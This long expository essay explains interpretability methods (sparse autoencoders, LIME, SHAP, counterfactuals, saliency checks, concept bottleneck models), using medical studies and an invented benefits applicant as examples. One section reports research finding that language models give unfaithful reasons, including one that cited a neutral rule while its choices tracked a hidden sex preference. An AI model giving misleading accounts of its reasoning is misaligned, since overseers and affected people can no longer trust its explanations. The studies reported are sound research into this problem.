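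An immunologist then tried to interpret 20 latents and 20 of the original numbers from each of two networks, without knowing which were which. The latents were easier to interpret. Some corresponded to cell types, such as muscle cells, and others to processes, such as the release of signalling molecules. But for nearly half of the latents, neither the expert nor an automated search of known biological pathways found an interpretation. Claye and colleagues think gaps in current biological knowledge may explain some of these failures. With only one expert, it is hard to tell whether a latent is obscure or just outside that person's field.

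The benefits office could do the same with Ms Meyer's file by replacing her inputs one at a time with those of a similar applicant. This might show that her category depends mainly on the number of adults at her address. But someone sleeping on a friend's sofa and someone hiding a partner's income can have identical records, so somebody would still have to phone her to settle the argument between the two officials.

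### What Glyph found

Holland and colleagues tested whether each latent predicted disease. They chose 141 diagnoses that the embeddings predicted well and looked for patients who first received one of them between one and four years after the scan. For each latent and diagnosis, they calculated an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of the diagnosis double when the latent's value rises by one standard deviation.

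With 604,185 pairs to test, some would appear associated by chance, so the researchers divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of pairs. In the 14,652 patients from the Stanford hospital where they had trained the autoencoders, 4,463 associations met this stricter threshold, involving 397 latents. They then applied the same latents, without retraining, to patients who had not been included in the search.

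| Patients | Associations tested | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Same Stanford hospital, 3,667 other patients | 4,463 | 69.3% |
| Community hospital, 17,224 patients | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic, 6,085 patients | 3,109 | 54.7% |

The Mayo Clinic test left out the laboratory latents because fewer than a third of the patients there had a recorded result.

One latent from the reports, which Glyph named cirrhosis of the liver with swollen veins, predicted liver cancer in all four groups of patients. The odds ratio was 2.45 in the original group and between 1.64 and 2.55 in the other three. Doctors already know cirrhosis can lead to liver cancer, so this association is a good sign that the name fits.

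Many of the other associations seem to reflect little more than the tendency of people who are already ill to become more ill. The researchers adjusted each association for age, sex, race, weight, smoking and alcohol use, and for up to ten other latents. Only 26.8 percent of the associations in the original patients remained after adjustment. The latent for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations, which makes sense because fluid collects there in several serious illnesses. These figures are not firm because they depend on a rule for excluding closely related latents, and the researchers set its threshold by inspection.

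Glyph also adds a little to what doctors already measure. Across 21 diseases, adding ten latents to the risk markers in published research raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who later gets the disease above one who does not. Predictions for dementia did not improve. Associations found using the diagnosis codes already in patients' records reproduced less often in the other Stanford patients than Glyph's did, at 49.1 percent against 69.3 percent. But the codes produced over three times as many associations, so roughly 7,500 of theirs reproduced, compared with 3,095 of Glyph's.

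### Patterns that radiology reports leave out

Glyph named only the latents that predicted at least one disease. In the other Stanford patients, 88.6 percent of the names for latents from the reports passed the test, compared with 52.5 percent for latents from the scans. To name the image latents, the language model worked only from the reports accompanying the scans. So for nearly half of the image latents that predict disease, the reports did not consistently mention what the patients' scans had in common.

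Radiologists can see some of the patterns that fail the naming test. One image latent, labelled I76, predicted sepsis and bacterial pneumonia but failed the test. When radiologists looked at the scans with high I76 values, they found severely distended loops of bowel filled with fluid. That description uses familiar words, but the reports had not included it consistently.

I87 is harder to interpret. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other latent, and 52 of those associations remained after adjustment. The researchers covered small parts of 15 patients' scans and found that I87's value depended mostly on the spleen, the liver, nearby veins and the first part of the small intestine. It is correlated with earlier gallbladder removal and, more weakly, with cirrhosis, but neither fully accounts for its predictions. Holland and colleagues call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary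 pattern", a name that describes only its location. They raise the possibility that the network has learned a sign of disease that medicine has not recognised.

An unnamed latent may be a mixture with no single meaning, since some latents needed a combination of several distinct findings to describe them. It may also reflect signs of treatment, as other latents did. Those latents responded to tubes, drains and the after-effects of surgery, which predict illness because doctors treat people who are already ill.

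Still, the scans seem to contain useful information that the reports lack. The researchers combined the latents for hardened and calcified arteries into two groups, one from scans and one from reports. After adjustment for known risk factors, the scan group still predicted dementia, with an odds ratio of 1.41, while the report group no longer did. A doctor given a risk score based on the scan therefore can't always check it against the report. She may have to go back to the images, and for a latent like I87 she would need example scans to know what to look for.

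### Names for random networks

All of this assumes that the latents reflect something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested that assumption by replacing the weights of language models with random numbers, so that the resulting networks had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and the randomised networks and had another language model name 100 latents from each autoencoder. They then tested the names on new text by having the language model judge whether an experimenter had marked the right words for a given name.

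In many settings, especially in larger models, the randomised networks scored about as well as the trained ones, so the method couldn't reliably distinguish between them. Scores did fall close to chance when the researchers fed in fresh noise for every word, so the method didn't always produce high scores.

A likely reason is that the text already has structure, and even a random network preserves much of it. If the benefits office put caseworkers' notes through an untrained network, every occurrence of "eviction" would still produce similar numbers. A latent could respond to that word, and a language model would correctly name it "mentions of eviction", although the network had learned nothing about eviction.

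When Heap and colleagues looked at which words activated each latent, they did find a difference that the naming scores had not shown. In the randomised networks, a latent tended to respond to one word or a few. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract.

Korznikov and colleagues instead tested sparse autoencoders on artificial embeddings built from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each embedding combined about 20 of them. The researchers gave four types of sparse autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct number to activate. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance in the embeddings, but three of them recovered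 only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which activates the same number of latents for every embedding, recovered 43 percent.

The autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features. This is a concern for institutions because their unusual cases are often the ones that need a person's judgement. Ms Meyer, for example, moved because of a fire. Even if the network had a feature for people displaced by fires, an autoencoder could rebuild the embeddings very well without finding it.

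The results may not transfer directly to Glyph, which combines the TopK rule with the nested training used by one of the weaker types. The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike signs of disease. TopK did recover 99.9 percent of the features when all were equally common.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. In the best of the handicapped versions, each latent's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The names for its latents scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder. It also did about as well at changing a fact in the model's output, such as placing Paris in Japan while still describing its inhabitants as French speakers, scoring 0.73 against the ordinary autoencoder's 0.72.

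This result is easy to overstate. An angle of 37 degrees leaves some room for learning, and the rest of the autoencoder trained normally. Learning the directions does help, since explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell to around 0.6 when the researchers fixed the directions completely. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how sparse autoencoders are evaluated, but do not claim that the autoencoders are useless.

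### What replication can still support

These experiments weaken the claim that a well-named latent must be one of the network's own categories. A name that passes testing shows that the description fits the cases, and an accurate reconstruction shows that the latents together preserve most of the information. Neither shows that another autoencoder would divide the embedding the same way. Claye and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on different data, or from different random starts, often extract different concepts. Glyph's 397 latents therefore don't establish how many signs of disease its networks have learned. A hospital that retrained its autoencoder might find that some of the names its doctors had learned no longer matched any latent.

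The replication of Glyph's associations is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the names. A latent is a fixed procedure for turning a scan into a number. If higher numbers are associated with more liver cancer in hospitals that had no part in developing the procedure, the number is a useful warning sign, whatever it represents and whether or not the network uses it as a unit.

But replication doesn't show that the recipe has found one of the network's own categories. Very ill patients differ from healthier ones in many ways at once, so even an arbitrary mixture of features might predict disease in every hospital. More specific results are better evidence. The cirrhosis latent was associated with 9 of 11 liver diseases, and 6 of the associations remained after adjustment. A doctor would expect this pattern from cirrhosis, and a random mixture would be unlikely to produce it. I87,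 by contrast, predicts diseases in all 11 groups, so it could be a new sign of disease or a measure of general ill health that the adjustments didn't remove.

The outcome data are limited too, because they come from diagnosis codes, which hospitals record late or not at all. Some diseases counted as future ones may already have been present at the time of the scan. Doctors also can't infer what to treat from a risk marker alone. Draining fluid from a patient's abdomen, for example, won't necessarily prevent the illnesses that the fluid predicts.

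### Learning a category without a name

People can sometimes recognise a category before they have a word for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess grandmasters categories that AlphaZero had formed and human players apparently lacked.

AlphaZero considers many possible continuations of a game before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction *v* in its embeddings that satisfied

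v · (embedding on the chosen line) ≥ v · (embedding on the rejected line)

at each step they compared. Among all the directions that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most of its entries at or near zero. In other cases they reversed the inequality, to find what AlphaZero was trying to avoid.

The researchers tested whether the candidate concepts could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by checking whether studying example positions helped it choose the right move in new ones. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then discarded 27.1 percent of the rest because AlphaZero's own games did not consistently account for them better than human games did.

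Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human experiment. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
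|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, drew a pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently pointless detour weakened the opposing king by making the pawn advance, which later allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. The grandmaster who studied this concept got none of four puzzles right beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept loosely, but concede that it is not clear exactly what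 its examples have in common.

The study is small, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. All four players studied AlphaZero's solutions, and no comparison group studied other strong moves. The players may just have learned to look for odd-looking moves, although players at this level do that anyway. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance. The researchers did run a comparison for the machine student, which learned more from positions from a concept than from random positions.

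An investigator at the benefits office could learn in a similar way, by studying twenty files with high values for Ms Meyer's category and then trying to spot it in new ones. If she succeeded, she would know which cases belong to it without choosing between her colleagues' names for it. But she would have less reason than a chess player to trust what she had learned. AlphaZero plays better than any human, so a grandmaster who learns to choose its moves has probably improved. The benefits model was trained on the marks of past investigators, so someone who learns its category may only be learning their habits.

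Medicine is more promising because the categories can be checked against patients' later health, which doesn't depend on anyone's earlier opinion. One group of radiologists could study scans with high and low values of I87 while a second group studied scans chosen at random, and both could then sort new scans. If the first group did better, doctors could start looking for the pattern in their patients before anyone had agreed on a name for it.

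## What do after-the-fact explanations show about a model's reasons?

An investigator with a queue of flagged applications has no time to study twenty other files to learn what Ms Meyer's category looks like. She may instead get a post-hoc explanation on her screen. A separate method, or the model itself, generates this account of the score after the model has been trained. Some methods fit a simpler model around the case, some divide the score among the input variables, and some search for a change to the input that would have led to a different result. Language models can also write reasons in ordinary sentences.

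### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which explains one output at a time and needs no access to the model's inner workings. It describes the case as a list of items that a person can read, such as the words in a letter or the facts in a file. It switches some of the items off at random, runs the altered case through the model, and repeats this many times. Then it fits a simple model to the scores. The explanation of case x is the simple model g that minimises

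Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered cases z. The original model gives z the score f(z), and the simple model gives it g(z). The weight π(z) shrinks as z becomes less like x, so the simple model only has to be accurate near x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of items in the explanation.

Suppose the office applies LIME to the logistic regression that gave Ms Meyer 0.61. Her recent move, missing document and earlier application can be on or off in eight combinations, so the method can try them all. If it weights them equally, the best simple model is

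score ≈ 0.22 + 0.21 × (recent move) + 0.11 × (missing document) + 0.06 × (earlier application)

This gives Ms Meyer 0.60, which is very close. Suppose the office allows only two items, to keep the screen readable. LIME drops the earlier application, and the new simple model gives her 0.58 whether or not she has applied before. An investigator would wrongly conclude that the earlier application had no bearing on whether the office checked her. Without it, her score would have been just under the cut-off and no investigator would have opened the file.

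The readable items used in an explanation can also be unable to express the model's reason. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains images by switching patches of the picture on and off, and no set of patches can express that the whole picture is brown. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well LIME's simple model fits the original model and telling the user the result.

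A good fit doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping numerical inputs into bands, as an office might do with ages. With three bands of equal width, the weight that LIME gave to age shifted by more than the method's random variation, while the typical measure of fit barely changed.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

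Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint gain among the players who contributed to it. In SHAP the players are the input variables, and the gain is the difference between the model's output for a case and what it would predict without any information about that case.

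An invented model scores applications from 0 to 100 using two variables. A is the number of adults registered at the address, and B is the time since the applicant last moved. One applicant shares an address with four other adults and moved last month. The applicant's score is 10 with neither variable known, 30 with only A, 20 with only B, and 60 with both. How much each variable adds depends on which is known first, so the method averages each variable's contribution over the possible orders.

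| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 | 30 |
| B, then A | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A therefore gets 30 points and B gets 20, which together account for the rise from 10 to 60. With n variables, the share of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of variables that leaves out i, |S| is the number of variables in S, and v(S) is the score when only those variables are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly the variables in S come before i.

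Lundberg and Lee show that only this division satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's output. A variable missing from the case must get a share of zero. And if the model changes so that a variable contributes the same or more, whichever other variables are known, its share must not fall. Because only one division meets these conditions, the result can look like the one correct answer.

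The proof assumes v(S) is known, but most models can't compute a score with a variable missing, so someone has to supply a value for it. Suppose the analyst took missing values from a typical resident of the city, who lives alone and last moved ten years ago. A colleague prefers to use a typical applicant for income support, who also lives alone but moved two years ago. The model gives 50 to someone with five adults at the address who moved two years ago, so A alone now gives 50 instead of 30. The other three scores stay the same, so A adds 40 in either order and B adds 10.

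The same model gives the same applicant 60 points, but the split can be either 30 and 20 or 40 and 10. One split explains why she scores higher than a typical resident and the other why she scores higher than a typical applicant, so neither is the only explanation for her score. An investigator who sees only the two numbers can't tell which comparison they are based on.

The averaging also hides the effect of combining the two variables. In the comparison with a typical resident, A alone adds 20 points and B alone adds 10, but the two together add 50. The other 20 points come from the combination of a crowded address and a recent move, which is the closest thing this model has to a learned category. SHAP splits these points equally between the two variables, so its explanation doesn't show the combination.

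*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several other ways to fill the gap and finds that they give very different results. One version averages the model's output over real cases that share the values already known. The paper applies it to a regression that predicted the progress of diabetes in data on 442 patients. The regression used only three of the ten available variables, but the method still gave some credit to the other seven, including the patient's sex.

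Some explanation methods can credit a variable the model doesn't use, because that variable is correlated with one it does use. Learning a patient's sex might change what one expects the model to predict, so the credit isn't necessarily an error. But an auditor who wanted to know whether the model used sex would draw the wrong conclusion. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to fill in all missing values from a single reference case, which gives unused variables no credit. That method can create combinations of values that no real person has, and its results depend on the choice of reference case.

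*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that every attribution method depends on assumptions of this kind. It recommends that researchers report the assumptions with the result. A benefits office could likewise print "compared with a typical applicant" beside the shares.

### Finding a change that would alter the result

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing the score at all. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. To find such a statement, a program looks for an altered record x′ that is close to the real record x but leads to a chosen output y′. It minimises

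λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The distance d is the sum, over all the variables, of

|xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median distance of variable k from its own median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a variable that differs a lot from person to person. Using absolute differences instead of squares favours explanations that change only one or two variables.

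Ms Meyer would have fallen below the cut-off with either no missing document or no earlier application. If the MAD is 1 for missing documents and 2 for earlier applications, the first change has a distance of 1 and the second only 0.5. The closest counterfactual is therefore that she would have escaped the check if she had never applied before. This is true but doesn't help her, because she can't undo the earlier application, whereas she can supply the document. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what they are able to change.

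The counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race. For one student with a grade average of 3.7, they asked what changes would have lowered the prediction to the average. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the MAD measure, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell from 48 to 32.4. For Black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

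Counterfactuals are easier to check than the other methods' explanations, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered record and see whether the output changes. But each counterfactual covers only one alternative. It also treats the variables as if they could change separately, although Ms Meyer would probably have a different number of adults at her address if she had not moved. Wachter and colleagues intend counterfactuals to help people understand, contest or change a decision, and say that counterfactuals don't describe the model's internal logic.

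### The category that the explanation leaves out

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals describe a model's result in terms of its inputs, or of readable items that stand in for them. For Ms Meyer's neural network, an attribution would assign separate shares of the result to her recent move, the number of adults at her address and the gap in her bank statements. A counterfactual might change one of these facts. Neither would show the investigator that the network had grouped them together, so neither could settle the two officials' disagreement about what the group means.

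The gap is wider for text and images. Ribeiro and colleagues build their explanations from words even when the model works with embeddings, because people can't read embeddings. An explanation that highlights part of a scan gives only a location, as with the latent I87.

Analysts could apply SHAP to latents instead of inputs, so that each candidate category gets a share. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tried this with 116 latents from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers changed each latent and compared the effects with the SHAP shares. The shares gave some indication of which latents mattered most, with rank correlations of about 0.26 and 0.28 in the two versions of the test, where 1 is a perfect match. But they did not reliably show whether a latent pushed the output up or down, which an investigator would want to know before reading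 anything into a category's name.

### Testing attributions against the model

The best-known early test of faithfulness concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing the networks had learned remained. If a map explained the trained network, it should have changed when the weights were replaced.

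Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Maps from two simpler methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, did change. The maps that hardly changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using the network. They seemed convincing because a person looking for a bird would also look for its outline.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. The researchers conclude that an explanation can't show how CT scans relate to diagnoses if it stays the same when the diagnoses are shuffled.

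*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes later work arguing that the test's results depend on the kind of image. Guided backpropagation passed a revised test that used pictures containing several objects or parts of objects. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be suitable for some uses. Passing is only weak evidence in a method's favor, since a map can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong things.

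Researchers can also compare explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which variables ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

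The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and confirmed that the methods often disagreed. They showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86 percent of their responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. The researchers also note that people can manipulate some of these methods to produce misleading explanations.

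Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is false, as Ms Meyer's case shows. LIME gave her earlier application a positive weight of 0.06. For a weighted sum like the office's formula, if the variables are independent, SHAP gives each variable its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If 20 percent of applicants have moved recently, and the average applicant has 0.6 missing documents and 1.4 earlier applications, the SHAP shares of her *z* are 0.72 for the move, 0.20 for the document and −0.10 for the earlier application.

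LIME counts the earlier application against her, and SHAP counts it in her favour. Both are right about the formula, because her single earlier application gives her a higher score than having none would, but a lower one than having the average number would. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two such explanations is correct is usually the wrong question. That is fair to the methods, but it doesn't help an investigator who sees the word "lowered" on screen and doesn't know what the score is being compared with.

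*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with developers setting how much disagreement to allow. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement between two explanations doesn't make either one faithful to the model.

More direct tests compare attributions with what the model does when someone changes its inputs. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to groups of models that predicted about equally well. On Californian housing data, both methods failed the main faithfulness check 6 percent of the time. On wine quality data, SHAP failed 26 percent of the time and LIME 20 percent, though both still did much better than random attributions. The researchers think the wine data were harder because the 11 chemical measurements are correlated. If they are right, welfare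 and hospital records may well be difficult too, since the facts in them are seldom independent.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that LIME's faithfulness scores varied more than those of a version of SHAP or a method that simply removes variables. Scores also tended to be lower when the models agreed on a wrong answer. An investigator most needs to find the mistake in those cases, and she would have no disagreement between models to alert her. The scores can overstate how faithful some of the methods are, because those methods alter inputs in much the same way as the test does.

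### Reasons in a language model's own words

A language model can name the category, which attributions can't do. For example, it might write that Ms Meyer appears to be staying with friends after losing her home. But the name may be plausible without being faithful to the model's reasons.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six language models on 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. In one question about a newborn, a model cited the baby's facial features and a heart defect. Deleting the facial features didn't change its answer, but deleting the heart defect did.

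Across all the models, deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3 percent of the time, with individual models ranging from 13 to 33 percent. The rate was 21 percent when the original answer was correct and 40 percent when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add reasons that sound medical.

The explanations may be better than this test suggests, because a good diagnosis often has several findings in its favour, any one of which could be removed without changing the conclusion. A doctor who honestly listed them all might fail the same test. The model's wrong answers may also be low-confidence ones, which almost any change to the question would change. The models that Bolla and colleagues tested sometimes gave different answers to an identical question, so some of the changes may be due to chance. The researchers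 say that the test measures how sensitive the output is, not what happens inside the model.

The researchers also found that two models gave the same answer 81 percent of the time on average but shared only about 9 percent of their cited concepts. This low overlap could concern a hospital that uses a second model to confirm the first, though part of the difference may come from how the models word or select their reasons. When the researchers repeated the same question to a single model, its own lists of concepts overlapped by only 3 to 14 percent.

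In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 language models short profiles and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Each model answered and explained its answer. Another language model then read a second real profile that differed from the first in one or two facts, and guessed how the original model would answer, once with the explanation and once without.

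The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is the share of errors it removes, 0.10 / 0.30, or about a third. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles and five predictors, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent, depending on which model wrote the explanation. The result also held for the reasoning that models write before they answer.

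A model's own explanations were more helpful than those from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that language models have some access to their own decision criteria. If the explanations were only plausible stories about the case, a stronger model should have been able to write them just as well.

Still, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it avoids taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. An official who read only the first explanation would have thought the model followed a neutral rule.

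The study suggests that this kind of hidden preference isn't the main reason explanations mislead. When the task was to predict income, explanations were most likely to mislead about the effects of education and occupation, while changes in sex, race or age made no clear difference. The models seem to have given poor descriptions of how they used the facts that mattered most to the task.

These findings are compatible with those of Bolla and colleagues, because a list of reasons can include several that made no difference and still help the reader predict what the model will do. But a caseworker may not gain as much as the predictors did, because they were language models and read profiles much shorter than a real case file. Readers may also trust a well-written reason more than it deserves. In an experiment with 320 participants, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making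 with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that written explanations led people to follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

### Whether a partial explanation can be good enough

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that post-hoc explanations share a problem, whatever method produces them. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model in some cases, and the person relying on it may not know which. She concluded that institutions should make high-stakes decisions using models that people can understand directly.

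People who develop post-hoc methods largely accept that their explanations don't fully capture the model. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and offer SHAP for more complex models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* says that explanations are by nature simplified approximations.

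The usual reply is that science also relies on simplified accounts, which can leave out most of what is true and still serve a limited purpose. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, which is false of every real gas. Engineers still use it because, at ordinary temperatures and pressures, it gives nearly the right answer and shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related.

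Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model correctly classified 94 percent of posts outside its training data, but LIME's explanation of one classification showed that the model was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99 percent of the posts containing "Posting" were about atheism. The explanation was enough to show that the model would fail on other texts, even without a complete account of how it worked. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as one signal among several for checking a model.

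But engineers know that the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressure and near the point where a gas turns to liquid, and they know roughly by how much. The investigator who reads Ms Meyer's two-item LIME explanation has no such guidance. The explanation is misleading about the fact that pushed the score over the cut-off, and the screen shows no warning. The reply therefore works better for developers, who can run further tests, than for someone who has to decide about one applicant.

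Rudin's objection also applies more strongly to some explanations than to others. A simple model that approximates the original will be wrong in some cases. A counterfactual describes only one case, so it can be incomplete without being false. Ms Meyer can learn that supplying one document would have brought her below the cut-off, and this is true even if it leaves out most of what the model does.

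Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what the reader wants to know. The investigator who has heard about the fire needs to know whether the recent move raised the score. With the office's formula, LIME and SHAP both rank the move first, and a counterfactual without it gives a score of 0.39, so any of the three would give her reason to discount the score. But none of them would show her what a category inside the neural network means.

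## Can a model be made to reason in its users' concepts?

Rudin's advice to use models that people can understand directly is hard to follow when the important facts are in caseworkers' notes or in images, because a simple formula can't read them. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in its modern form in 2020, is a compromise. A neural network reads the file and scores the case on a list of concepts that people have chosen and named. The model then computes its output from those scores alone.

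### From file to concepts to score

The encoder, g, turns a case x into a list of concept scores between 0 and 1. The predictor, f, turns those scores into the output:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Suppose the benefits office builds a model with three concepts: "undeclared household", "sleeping on a friend's sofa" and "missing evidence". The two officials' rival names for Ms Meyer's category are now separate concepts, and training gives them weights with opposite signs:

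z = −1.0 + 1.5 × (undeclared household) − 0.5 × (friend's sofa) + 0.8 × (missing evidence)

| Ms Meyer | Encoder's score | Adds to *z* | Adds to *z* after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Undeclared household | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Friend's sofa | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Missing evidence | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *z* | | 0.45 | −0.60 |
| Final score | | 0.61 | 0.35 |

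The investigator phones Ms Meyer and learns that the other adults at her address are friends who took her in after the fire and don't share their money with her. The investigator sets "undeclared household" to 0, and the score falls from 0.61 to 0.35, below the cut-off of 0.56. She can correct the mistaken concept and see how the score changes, whereas a post-hoc explanation would only have let her decide to discount the score.

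The predictor uses only the concept scores, so the table shows the actual calculation, not an approximation. But the encoder is an ordinary neural network, and the investigator can't see why it gave "undeclared household" 0.70. Even an accurate concept score may rest on the wrong evidence. Panousis and Marcos (2026) note in *Clarity* that older image classifiers often identified traits that aren't visible in a picture from whatever tended to appear alongside them. The office's encoder might likewise rely on the number of adults at the address.

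### Where the concepts come from

Someone has to choose the concepts and then label the training files with them. Experts can do both, but labelling 3,000 old applications with even three concepts takes 9,000 judgements. The office would also have to guess which concepts will matter.

Developers therefore often use a language model to propose the concepts, and a vision-language model, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to label the images. According to Panousis and Marcos, this typically produces thousands of concepts, too many for anyone to inspect. The labels can also be wrong in ways that help the model. If a false concept happens to separate two classes of picture, training does not discourage the model from using it. Panousis and Marcos found that, in a range of models, high accuracy often meant that the concepts were less correct.

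Concept accuracy, the usual test, can be high even when every concept the model shows the user is false. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 concepts on a list apply to a picture, and the model picks 10 others. It is wrong about 20 concepts and right about 980, so its concept accuracy is 98 percent. Panousis and Marcos instead measure precision, the share of the concepts the model picks that are correct, which is zero in this example. Their Clarity score combines precision with the model's accuracy and the share of concepts it does not pick. In a study with human participants, the score matched people's trust in the models more closely than standard measures did.

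Another way to save labour is to label only broad concepts. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts with labels such as "contains vegetables" and uses sparse autoencoders to look for finer groups, such as "contains onions", within the model's embeddings. Users can then correct concepts at both levels. An expert still has to name each new group by looking at examples, so the office could again disagree about what Ms Meyer's category means.

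### When a score carries more than its name

Developers often train the encoder and the predictor together, by minimising

λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the output)

With a small λ, training prioritizes the output over the concepts. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary neural network with meaningless labels on its middle layer. Even with a larger λ, a concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't convey. Researchers call this leakage.

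Suppose past investigators marked applicants who had missing evidence and had also just changed jobs, but the office left job changes off its list. For simplicity, suppose also that the model's only concept is "missing evidence" and its formula is *z* = −7.5 + 10 × (missing evidence).

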